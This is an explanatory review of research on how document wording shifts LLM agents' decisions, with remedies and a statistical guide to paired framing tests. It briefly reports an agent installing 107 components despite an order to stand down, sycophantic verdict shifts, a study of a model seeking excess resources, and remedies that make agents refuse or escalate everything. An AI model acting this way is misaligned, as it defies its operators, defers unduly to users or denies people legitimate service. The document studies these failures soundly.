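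Some movement is defensible, because a partner supervises the audit and may have a good reason for disagreeing. The cases also have no correct answer, so the results show how much the models' estimates moved but not whether they got worse.

The models took account of who was speaking. When the company's finance chief said an estimate was too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, and Haiku did so in about a third of trials. Yet most models changed the estimate for an auditor from another firm, who had no authority over them but also nothing to gain. They seem to have discounted the finance chief's view because of the conflict of interest. They were more sceptical than many shopping agents were of sellers, perhaps because an auditor's role calls for scepticism.

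The direction of the pressure mattered too. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards the higher, more cautious estimate, whoever was asking. Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion, or the finance chief hint at a job. These hints made the models move less, and many of their answers described the job offer as a threat to the auditor's independence. However, both hints also praised the model's work, and the praise may have contributed to this reduction.

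### Headlines and trades

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) tested agents over three market periods, each lasting most of a year or longer. Every fifth trading day, an agent saw prices and recent headlines for 56 large US companies and decided what to buy and sell. All five models that traded actively were more likely to buy a company's shares when its news was more positive.

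Wang repeated the simulations with two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to find out what the headlines contributed. In some runs the agents saw no headlines, and in others they saw each company's headlines under a different company's name. The swap changes the facts as well as the wording, so it should have a larger effect than reframing a headline.

Neither removing the headlines nor swapping them had a clear effect on the agents' returns. Removing them changed returns by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7), and swapping them by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). Yet the agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions when they saw the correct headlines.

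Returns are a poor measure of whether the agents acted differently. The tone of the news barely predicted the next week's prices, so an agent could have bought quite different shares without earning more or less. An average across agents can also hide changes in opposite directions. Without headlines, Luna kept 14 percentage points more of its money in shares, while Gemini kept 6 points less.

The agents' sales are more informative. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had bad news in the previous three days, compared with 20.3% of their other holdings. When Wang hid the headlines, the agents still sold 31.2% of the holdings with bad news, apparently because of what the prices showed. After pairing the runs, Wang estimated that seeing the headlines raised sales of those holdings by 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +4.5. The headlines may have had a small effect,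 but nearly all of the sales that someone reading the logs would attribute to them would have happened anyway.

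## Why wording moves a model, and what reduces the effect

A model's stated reasons don't reliably explain why wording affects it, as the trading agents showed. Better evidence comes from comparing models with different training, looking at what happens inside them, and changing their input. So far, researchers have learned more about how to reduce the effect than about what causes it.

### Patterns learned from human text

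Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

Pretraining could easily produce a sensitivity to wording. In human writing, "the patient claims" tends to be followed by different sentences than "the patient reports", and a model that predicts text well has to learn the difference. That association may then affect which treatment the model chooses. This explanation is conjecture for retrieved documents, but researchers have looked for the origin of other biases.

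*Instructed to Bias* (2023) found cognitive biases in models fine-tuned on instructions, but left open whether the biases came from pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Even if a bias is stronger after fine-tuning, the model may have learned it earlier. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 good examples can bring out strong abilities, which suggests fine-tuning often reveals what a model already has.

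The same paper uses cross-tuning to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. If the instruction data causes the biases, models that receive the same data should develop similar ones, whereas if pretraining causes them, a model's biases should stay much the same whichever instruction data it receives. The paper concludes that pretraining creates the biases and fine-tuning modifies them.

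### Training on human preferences

Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. This could make a model too deferential to documents if raters reward it for following the material provided, but there is little evidence for this. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traces sycophancy to preference training, but sycophancy is deference to a user rather than to a document. The paper also classes a tendency to pick the first option in a list as a bias caused by such training. That was an assumption behind its categories, and the study didn't compare models before and after the training.

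Other explanations based on training are equally tentative. In the study of patients' notes, judgemental wording worsened Claude's attitude scores less than any other model's. Huang and colleagues (not the *CogBias* team) suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. Cherep and colleagues point out that shopping agents don't share the limits on attention and memory that psychologists use to explain human biases, so training data and rewards seem more likely causes. Neither study tested its explanation by varying the training.

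### Reasonable inference

A model may also respond to wording because the writer's choice of words is evidence. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since a model could learn from human text that "claims" often signals doubt, and then use that knowledge sensibly.

Some results fit this account. In the simulated audit, most models discounted an opinion from the finance chief, who had a stake in the answer. Other results don't fit, such as models treating a news outlet differently depending on whether they saw its age or its founding year. The effect of past refunds may or may not fit, because Yao and colleagues couldn't tell whether good past cases showed the model what a new request lacked or just raised its standards.

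The coin-toss test would be more direct. If a model were told that a coin toss had chosen the wording and still responded to it, inference could not explain the response.

### What researchers can measure inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *CogBias* looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to biases, then tried to remove them. It used two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and tested classic biases such as anchoring on an irrelevant number and choosing an option because of its place in the order. It didn't test the wording of retrieved documents.

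The researchers first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a prompt contained a bias trigger or an added instruction to be objective. The probe was more than 99% accurate, but they realised that it was only detecting the instruction. They then gave both types of prompt guidance of the same form, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. Average accuracy was still 97.8%.

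The second result shows that the model represents the two kinds of guidance differently, but it doesn't identify the cause of a biased answer. The prompts still contained different words, such as "often" in one and "do not reliably" in the other, and a probe could use the model's representation of those words.

Changing the activations is a stronger test. The researchers subtracted the average difference between the two kinds of prompt while the model was running:

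h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the average difference, and α sets the strength of the change. The best settings reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. But subtracting random patterns also reduced bias, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in almost any direction, and is weak evidence of where a bias is located.

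The intervention barely affected Llama's average performance on 25 other benchmarks. Qwen's performance fell by 19.0 percentage points with the settings that reduced judgement biases such as anchoring, and by at most 1.1 points with the settings for social stereotypes and option order. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a business that uses Claude or GPT through an API couldn't apply it. Most organisations have to change what the model reads, how it answers or what it is allowed to do instead.

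### Warnings and labels

The simplest change is to warn the model about slanted text. Yun and colleagues tested several warnings with abstracts of clinical trials. One prompt correctly stated whether the abstract contained spin, and another gave the model's own earlier verdict on whether it did. In a third version, the model had to check for spin and rate the treatment in the same answer. The table shows how much higher the models rated a treatment's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the abstract had spin.

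| What the model was given | 30 expert-edited pairs | 150 further abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| A correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Its own earlier label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| An instruction to look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |

A correct label roughly halved the gap in both sets, but someone has to know the right label first. The models' own labels helped with the first set but not with the second, where the models detected spin with an average accuracy of only 60%. Having the model look for spin and give its rating in the same answer is probably the most practical choice, since it needs no outside expert and no second call to the model.

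A smaller gap doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate. The abstracts in the first set also reported different results, so the ideal gap may not be zero. In the cervical screening example, when GPT-4o mini looked for spin first, its rating of the spun passage fell from 7 to 4, but its rating of the neutral passage also fell, from 3 to 2. Some of the benefit may come from the model rating everything lower.

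General instructions to be careful have had mixed results. In the *CogBias* experiments, which also included GPT-4o mini, such instructions greatly reduced the influence of option order but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on tests of judgement biases such as anchoring. The shopping agents described earlier still favoured certain positions on the page after being told to ignore position. Because a warning can make some decisions worse, developers should test it on the task in question.

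### More reasoning and self-made rewrites

Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of judgemental patient notes. They set reasoning effort to high or maximum, or had the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding. For each medical condition, they tested only the model that had shown the largest effect: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. These models had the most room to improve, so the results may not apply to the others.

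More reasoning reduced the effect, but it helped much less when a note contained many judgemental phrases. For Gemini on cirrhosis cases, the benefit almost disappeared. Rewriting notes in neutral language helped less than reasoning did, and neither did much to improve the models' attitudes to the patient.

More reasoning can also change decisions that have nothing to do with framing. When DeepSeek decided refund and insurance requests without any past cases, turning on reasoning cut its approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0%. A shop that turned on reasoning to reduce the influence of past cases could refuse many more customers.

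Neutral rewriting had surprisingly little effect, given that the prompt explained each type of judgemental language and clinical experts had helped refine it. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty recognising such language even though it influences them. This is plausible, as models were also poor at spotting framing in Liu's news experiment.

Another possible reason is that some of the judgemental phrases in the notes change the clinical information, such as how often a patient takes too much oxycodone. The prompt told the model to keep all objective clinical information, so a perfect rewriter would correctly leave part of the measured effect in place.

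Each model also rewrote its own notes, because Huang and colleagues thought hospitals would be unlikely to run a second model just for this. A separate, stronger model might work better. An organisation could also rewrite each record once, when a worker saves it, rather than every time an agent reads it.

### What neutral rewriting can delete

A rewrite that removes all slant may also remove evidence. In the earlier refund example, 75 of the 1,000 requests had files containing "claims", and 30 of those files (40%) had something wrong with them.

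If the software changes every "claims" to "reports", the agent can no longer pick out those 75 files and has to treat every customer as having a 10% chance of a problem. The change removes an unfair influence on decisions about the 45 honest customers, but it also removes a useful warning about the other 30.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the staff chose the word. If they write "claims" mainly about customers with foreign accents, removing the word helps. The rewriting model can't tell why they chose it, because it has only the same note as the agent.

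Hedges in technical text raise the same problem. A rewriter that cuts "while seeking to preserve" as padding could make an uncertain result sound certain.

A safer approach might be to turn the tone into a plain statement, such as "the support worker doubted the fault and gave no reason". The agent could then ask for the reason or look for the customer's photograph. This keeps the worker's doubt on record, although the agent might give it just as much weight as before. The shop could also ask staff to record what made them suspicious, to give the agent something to check.

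### Stating figures in a standard form

Rewriting is much safer when the two versions are mathematically equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 32 of their decisions with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stating both the 60% chance of success and the 40% chance of failure in every prompt.

Stating both figures reduced the share of comparisons in which advice differed between the gain and loss versions from 34.2% to 6.7%, which is about how often the models' advice varied on identical text. It also removed the average difference in how risky the models rated the action. Instructing the models to identify both probabilities and decide from them was less effective, and advice still differed in 22.8% of comparisons.

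Giving both figures works so well because it makes the two prompts nearly identical. The models may be just as sensitive to framing as before, but the framing differs much less. The change adds a few words and is easy to automate where a database stores the number. Automating it is harder in free text, where software must first find the figure and confirm what its complement means. The method doesn't work for a word like "claims", which has no complement to state.

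Consistent advice can still be bad advice. A model that told every user to refuse every investment would pass this test perfectly.

In *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), the model answers a question, rewrites the question in the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. On a test of social stereotypes, this method reduced the difference in results between positively and negatively framed questions by an average of 92% across eight small models.

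That test suits the method well because its questions don't contain enough information to choose between two people. The right answer is always "unknown", so any procedure that makes a model more cautious will raise its score. The same caution could lead an agent handling refunds to send every request to a manager.

The extra steps also contributed unequally. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to revise its answer reduced its bias score on disability from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On questions about gender, revision alone slightly widened the gap between the two framings, and the full method narrowed it by about a third. The full method takes four model calls per question, which would add up quickly for an agent that makes many decisions.

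### Balancing what the search returns

Restating a document can't help if the search has returned only one side of a dispute. Yang and colleagues put a small classifier between the search and the model. It picked two supporting documents, two opposing ones and a neutral one from the top 20 results, looking as far as the 50th if it couldn't fill a group. They also wrote a warning that the documents might be unbalanced, with an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

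The table shows the average stance of Claude Opus 4.8's answers after the researchers added seven one-sided documents per topic. Zero means supporting and opposing answers cancelled out.

| Documents added | No remedy | Warning only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing accounted for most of the reduction in the effect. A model warned that an argument is missing still has to come up with the argument itself, which is especially hard when it has been instructed to use only the documents provided.

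Picking documents with varied content was less reliable. It doesn't ensure a mix of views, because two articles can make different points and still take the same side. When opposing documents were added, slightly fewer of them got through than with balancing, but the answers still leaned towards opposition, at −0.148.

Classifying 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer when the classifier ran on a graphics processor, and about 16% as long on an ordinary processor. When no one-sided documents were added, balancing and the warning together raised a model's rating of how well the answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Ratings of accuracy and support from sources barely changed.

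An agent shouldn't aim for balance where the facts are settled, as with the recalled kettle, so a developer needs a way to decide which questions are disputed before turning the rule on. The rule also does not correct slanted wording within a single record, which is the refund agent's usual problem.

### Deciding stored cases again

Wrong decisions in old records can spread to new requests. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and showed the new decision in place of the stored one. They tested this on a database of 468 invented cases in which they reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions.

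They had planned to count the remedy a success if it removed at least 70% of the shift that wrong records caused. The four versions they tried removed an estimated 31% to 50%, and none of those reductions was clearly different from zero. However, the planned measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes. A later analysis measured only how far decisions moved towards the reversed records, in percentage points:

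| What the deciding model saw | Wrong records chosen at random | Wrong records among the likeliest to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions as stored | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Decisions made again by a model | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No recorded decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |

The check worked well by this measure, though the result is more tentative because the researchers chose the analysis afterwards. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well when the errors were random, and it needs no extra model calls.

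Even when the database had no errors, checking changed 22% to 30% of the decisions on new requests. Rerunning the original system changed 14.7%, so the checking model probably introduced some mistakes, although the increase over the rerun was statistically clear for only one of the four versions.

Correct records don't eliminate the influence of past cases either. In another of the researchers' experiments, the past cases had no decisions recorded. Seeing three that deserved approval lowered approval of a new request by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned nothing. Seeing three that deserved refusal raised it by 6.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

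When a policy leaves room for judgement, having the model decide old cases again also replaces the staff's way of applying the policy with the model's. It would be safer to leave the record unchanged and send a manager the cases where the two decisions differ.

### Stating what the user wants

Cherep and colleagues gave six of their shopping models a sentence about the user. When the sentence said that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared, while ratings and prices kept their influence. This was one of the most complete reductions of any effect in these studies.

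The drawback of stating a preference is that it can outweigh everything else. When told instead that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the models chose the endorsed product nearly every time and mostly ignored price and rating. Sentences about price and ratings had similar effects, and Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches.

This instruction may have worked better than most warnings because it named the cue and told the model what to do about it, whereas a warning about slant leaves the model to find the slant first. If so, it will work only for cues someone has thought of in advance, and it will discard good endorsements along with bad ones. A more precise instruction, such as a limit on how much extra to pay for a recommended product, might make the models less rigid, but the experiment didn't test one.

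The refund shop could similarly tell its agent to ignore the tone of staff notes and rely on the facts they record. That would be easy to try, but like neutral rewriting, it would also lead the agent to ignore a worker whose doubts were justified.

### Training a model to be consistent

All of these remedies have to be applied each time the model runs. A model can instead be trained to give the same answer to differently worded versions of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite one such method, Hejabi and colleagues' *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2026), which doesn't need labelled correct answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the source of the "Death Tax" example, applies the idea to politics.

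The hard part would be choosing the pairs. Training on "declined a referral" and "refused a referral" should teach a model to ignore a difference that doesn't matter, but if the pair were "has remained abstinent" and "claims to have remained abstinent", the model would learn to ignore whether the doctor vouches for the patient. A large set of automatically reworded documents would probably contain many pairs like the second, and the model could learn to overlook evidence in general.

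The training set would therefore also need pairs in which a small change of wording should change the answer. Without correct answers to learn from, a model could also become consistent by always refusing or always escalating.

### Requiring approval

An organisation can also limit the consequences of a biased decision. In the refund shop, the payment software could hold every refund above $50 until a person confirms it. The software has to enforce this, because an agent can misread or forget an instruction. In the Cincinnati incident, the agent installed 107 components despite a written order to stand down, but one of its commands failed because the system didn't grant it administrator rights.

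Such a control can prevent one kind of expensive mistake. If flattering text persuades the agent to make a payment it shouldn't, a person has a chance to stop the payment before it goes through.

The bias remains, and it can still do harm where the control doesn't apply. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent approves 72 of 100 refunds when the notes say "reports" and 58 when they say "claims". The manager sees the 58 approvals and may confirm them all, but never sees the 14 customers who were refused because of the wording, since refusing a refund doesn't move any money. To catch those cases, the shop would have to send some refusals for review as well.

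The wording may also influence the person who approves the decision. If the manager reads the same note as the agent, the word "claims" can influence both of them, as judgemental notes influenced the trainee physicians. If the manager reads only the agent's summary, it may keep the note's slant but leave out the photograph that would correct it. If the agent's recommendation is already selected on the screen, it also becomes a default, and people tend to accept defaults. Showing the manager the original evidence first, with nothing selected, would make the approval a better check on the agent's judgement.

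## Building a paired test and reading its result

The effect of wording depends heavily on the type of decision. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), eleven models changed 20.4% of their finance decisions but only 0.9% of their customer service decisions when nothing but the framing changed. A shop that wants to know whether staff notes sway its refund agent therefore has to test that agent on the kind of refund cases it handles.

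The basic method is to give the agent two versions of the same document and compare its decisions. Most of the work is matching the versions and interpreting the result correctly.

### Choosing a decision and the cases

The tester starts with one decision that has a clear set of outcomes. The refund agent can pay, refuse or pass the case to a person. The tester should record all three, because nearly all the changes that Zhang and colleagues found involved "uncertain" answers. For the main analysis, the tester can reduce the outcomes to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent paid without asking anyone.

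Before running a paired test, it helps to write down the question, the measures and the smallest shift that would matter, as Yao and colleagues did for their main experiments.

The cases should come from the shop's own records, with personal details removed. A random sample shows what happens on an ordinary day, but most ordinary requests are clear-cut, so the tester should add borderline cases. A few trial runs on unchanged files will show which cases are borderline.

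In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) show how much the choice of test cases can matter. They had models judge 240 short moral stories, then added a line in which the user disagreed. The matched control was the same prompt without that line. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories that were borderline for a model than on stories it had always judged the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on its ten borderline stories, but by an average of 25.5 points across all the stories.

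The consistent stories still mattered. They made up about half of the total effect for the three most affected models, because there were so many more of them. A tester who used only borderline cases would greatly overstate the everyday effect, while one who used only a random sample could miss how unreliable the agent is when a case is close. It is better to report the two groups separately and then combine them according to how common they are:

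overall shift = sum of (share of requests in a group × shift in that group)

If borderline cases make up 10% of the shop's requests and shift by 30 points, and the rest shift by 2 points, the overall shift is 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 2 = 4.8 points.

### Writing versions with the same facts

For each case, the tester lists every fact in the original note, including who said what and what evidence exists. Each new version must contain everything on the list and nothing else. The kettle note might look like this:

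| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Favourable | Customer reports that her kettle has stopped heating. Helpfully, she sent a photograph of the element. |
| Neutral | Customer reports that her kettle has stopped heating. She sent a photograph of the element. |
| Unfavourable | Customer claims that her kettle has stopped heating. She did send a photograph of the element. |

Rewording a document to change its framing can easily change the facts as well. "Customer explained that her kettle had stopped heating" implies that the kettle really is faulty, and "she eventually sent a photograph" adds a delay.

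The neutral version shows which wording caused a shift. If the agent approves 59% of cases with favourable notes, 58% with neutral ones and 47% with unfavourable ones, the shop should concentrate on the unfavourable notes.

Each framing also needs several paraphrases, because the effect can vary widely between them, as Chandramouli and Gernand found. Comparing two neutral paraphrases shows how often rewording alone changes a decision.

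Other people then have to check that the facts match. Two annotators checked all 240 of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios to make sure that both wordings described the same decision, circumstances and consequences, and that neither added an evaluative cue. The researchers revised any scenario that failed and had it reviewed again.

The refund shop could ask two people who don't know the purpose of the test to read each pair in random order and list anything they learn from one version but not the other. Someone who knows the facts are supposed to match may read less critically. Including a few pairs with a deliberate factual difference would show whether the checkers are paying attention. This check is worthwhile because even the clinical experts who prepared the patient notes for Huang and colleagues changed some facts along with the wording.

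A different group should say which version sounds more favourable. If they can't tell, finding no shift in the agent's decisions is very weak evidence that framing has no effect.

Even when both versions of a document state the same facts, the agent may be right to treat a colleague's choice of words as evidence. The tester can add a test in which a coin toss decides the wording and the agent's instructions say so. But if the shift in the agent's decisions then disappears, the agent may just have taken that statement as a hint to ignore tone.

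### Running the agent

Every run should start with an empty context and use the same model, instructions and settings as the live agent. The reasoning setting is especially important. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave good answers about as often as a model trained only on correct advice, but it did so 30 points less often with reasoning off. Kaplan was not testing documents, but the result suggests that findings from one reasoning setting may not apply to another.

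The tester should run the versions in random order, so that a change in the provider's service partway through doesn't affect one framing more than the other. The order of the material inside the context can also matter. Triedman and Shmatikov shuffled the arguments in each prompt, and Hwang and colleagues ran every scenario again with the labels of the two options swapped. Within a pair, though, the note should stay in the same place, or its position becomes a second difference between the versions.

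The agent also needs to make its decision at least twice from the same unchanged document. Kaplan calls the comparison of two such batches of decisions a null test, because the true difference is zero. In Kaplan's experiments, the 95% interval for one measure excluded zero in 2 of 40 null tests, the number expected by chance. If a shop's null tests show a clear difference much more often than one time in 20, something is wrong with the test itself.

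Finally, the log must record which case each decision belongs to. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, had results for each of 5,000 problems but did not link each problem's results across conditions, so paired tests were impossible. Its main comparison used only the averages of three runs.

### A changed fact that should matter

To catch an agent that ignores the notes altogether, the tester adds a positive control, a change that ought to alter the decision.

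In the kettle case, one control could replace the sentence about the photograph with "She says it stopped working after she dropped it". The shop gives refunds for faults but not for accidental damage, so the agent should now refuse the refund. The changed fact has to be in the same note as the wording under test. If the tester changed the purchase date in the database instead, an agent that ignored staff notes would still pass the control.

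Another control should give the agent a valid reason to be more lenient. For instance, the note in a doubtful case could add that a technician has confirmed the fault. Without this control, an agent that becomes stricter whenever a note looks unusual could pass the test.

The tester should set a pass mark in advance, such as the agent making the right change in at least 90% of control cases. The tester can also compare the framing effect with the control effect. If the dropped kettle lowers approvals by 80 points and unfavourable wording lowers them by 12, the wording has about 15% of the effect of a decisive fact. A manager may find this comparison more meaningful than the 12-point drop alone.

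### Net shift, flip rate and repeat disagreement

Suppose the tester compares the favourable and unfavourable versions of n cases. The agent approves b cases only with the favourable wording and c cases only with the unfavourable wording. Two measures follow:

net shift = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The net shift estimates the framing effect from paired cases. The tester calculates repeat disagreement the same way as the flip rate, but from two runs on the same document.

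A small net shift can hide many flips in opposite directions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured how often this happens when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the questions went from right to wrong after compression and another 17% went from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed.

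The flip rate catches such changes, but it also includes ordinary variation, so the tester has to compare it with repeat disagreement.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The refund agent decides each of 200 cases with a favourable note and, separately, with an unfavourable one. For the main comparison, the tester uses one run of one randomly chosen paraphrase per framing.

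| | Approved with unfavourable note | Not approved with unfavourable note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved with favourable note | 80 | 38 | 118 |
| Not approved with favourable note | 14 | 68 | 82 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The agent approves 59% of cases with favourable notes and 47% with unfavourable ones. The net shift is (38 − 14) / 200, or 12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce a difference like this. It uses only the 52 cases in which the decision changed. If wording made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so a split of 38 to 14 would be surprising. As Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give it, the statistic is

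(b − c)² / (b + c) = 24² / 52 ≈ 11.1

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and a value of 11.1 or higher in fewer than 1 in 1,000, so the effect is very unlikely to be a fluke.

Software often offers several versions of this test, and the choice matters when few decisions change. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a study of 21 children in which one child's condition changed in one direction and seven changed in the other. The plain version above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the "exact" version gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one too conservative. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which gives 0.039 for this study and did not exceed its intended error rate in any of the scenarios.

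A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is, so the tester also needs an interval. The standard error of the net shift is

√[(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(52 − 2.88) / 200 ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 12, from about 5 to 19 points. Pairing made the interval narrower than the roughly 2 to 22 points it would have been if the tester had treated the two columns of decisions as separate groups of 200 cases.

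Kaplan also recommends stating the smallest effect a test would probably detect. For an 80% chance of detection, that effect is 2.8 standard errors, or about 10 points here. A test of this size would often miss a true shift of 5 points.

### Where the flips come from

In the same example, the flip rate is 52 / 200, or 26%, and repeat disagreement averages 9% across the two versions. If wording had no effect, the tester would expect about 18 flips, roughly nine in each direction. The agent approved 38 cases only with a favourable note, which is far more than nine. The 14 flips in the other direction are not far above nine, so many of them may be ordinary variation.

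The gap between the two rates also shows how unevenly the effect falls. Let p be the chance that the agent approves a particular case with a favourable note, and q the chance with an unfavourable one. If the runs are independent, then on average

flip rate − repeat disagreement = average of (p − q)²

The gap is 0.17. If the note's tone had lowered every customer's chance of approval by the same 12 points, the gap would be only 0.12², or about 0.014. The actual figure is closer to what we would see if tone entirely decided the outcome for about 17% of customers and had no effect on the rest.

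Hwang and colleagues found evidence of the same distinction by running each version several times. They reworded the consequences of a choice to emphasise either the short or the long term. Llama 3.1 8B changed 30.2% of its decisions after this rewording, compared with 23.3% after a plain paraphrase. The gap was wider for flips in which the model's probability of choosing an option moved by at least 15 points. These made up 20.0% of decisions with the reworded consequences and 2.7% with the paraphrase. Most of the paraphrase flips were in cases close to 50–50, where a tiny shift is enough to change the decision.

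### More runs or more cases

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of uncertainty. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the tester has only a sample of the possible questions. Repeating the same questions reduces only the first source, so reducing the second requires more questions.

In the worked example, the 95% interval extends 6.9 points either side of the net shift. Running each version five times and averaging would narrow that to 5.8 points. Using the same number of runs to cover 1,000 cases instead of 200 would narrow it to 3.1. New cases need new pairs of notes and more checking, so extra runs may still be worthwhile when people's time is the main constraint.

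How much of the uncertainty comes from a model's own randomness differs between agents. In Kaplan's experiments, most of it did. A tester can estimate this share from two runs per version before deciding how to enlarge the test.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't show robustness

Suppose another shop also tests 200 cases. Its agent approves 24 only with favourable notes and 16 only with unfavourable ones. The net shift is 4 percentage points and McNemar's statistic is 1.6, well below 3.84, so the result isn't statistically significant.

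The shop's 95% interval runs from −2 to 10 points, so the data fit both no effect and an effect nearly as large as the first shop's. The shop therefore can't conclude that wording doesn't affect its agent. Huang and Zhang call results like this "unresolved".

Researchers often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

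The true flip rate may be above zero even when a test finds no flips. In the education decisions in *When Names Change Verdicts*, framing never changed a model's answer, but the 95% interval for the flip rate reached 3.4%.

To show that an effect is small, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, the largest shift the shop is willing to ignore. If the margin is 5 points, the agent passes when the whole 90% confidence interval for the net shift lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

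The table shows how the two kinds of test work together. The first two rows are the examples above, and all four rows are invented.

| Pairs | Net shift (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Reading, with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.0 | 5.1 to 18.9 | 6.2 to 17.8 | A clear effect, above the margin |
| 200 | 4.0 | −2.2 to 10.2 | −1.2 to 9.2 | Unresolved |
| 685 | 0.7 | −2.6 to 4.1 | −2.1 to 3.5 | No clear effect, and any effect is within the margin |
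| 3,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | A clear effect, but within the margin |

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, as in the last row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's margin of 10.

The shop has to choose the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm a shift would do. With 10,000 requests a month, a net shift of 5 points means 500 fewer approvals. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

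### How many pairs an equivalence test needs

If the true shift is zero, the approximate number of pairs is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

where d is the share of pairs in which the decisions disagree and m is the margin. The first number sets the 5% error rate and the second gives the test 80% power, meaning that an agent with no true shift would pass 80% of the time. With 20% of pairs disagreeing and a margin of 5 points,

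n = 8.56 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 685

The second number is 1.282 because an equivalence test can fail at either end of the margin, so Lakens's formula splits the 20% risk of failure into 10% for each end. Singh's planning tables use 0.842, the value for an ordinary test with 80% power. For this example, that would give 495 pairs and only about 60% power, so testers should increase the tables' figures by nearly 40%.

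Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of pairs needed, to about 2,740. The number also rises if the agent has a small true shift. With a true shift of 2 points and a margin of 5, the shop would need about 1,370 pairs for an 80% chance of passing.

A pilot with a few dozen cases is useful for planning because the formula depends on how often decisions disagree. If an agent changes its decision in only 5% of pairs, the test would need about 170 pairs for the same margin of 5 points. Borderline cases flip more often, so a test that uses them needs more pairs.

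Passing the equivalence test shows only that the net shift is small. The agent in the third row of the table still changed its decision in 20% of pairs. If repeat disagreement were also 20%, those flips would be ordinary inconsistency. If it were 9%, wording would be changing decisions in both directions, and the agent would be treating many customers differently because of a note's tone. The tester should report the gap between the flip rate and repeat disagreement alongside the net shift, and set a limit for each.

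### When the pairs are related

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. They aren't if a tester writes five paraphrases of the same case and counts them as five cases, because an agent that distrusts one version of the kettle note will probably distrust the others too.

Suppose the 200 pairs in the worked example came from 40 cases with five pairs each, and the shifts within a case had a correlation of 0.5. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 200 pairs then provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The interval widens from 5–19 points to about 0–24, so a result that looked very clear would barely be significant.

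This error is common in evaluations of language models. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation methods produced standard errors that were 40% to 60% too small.

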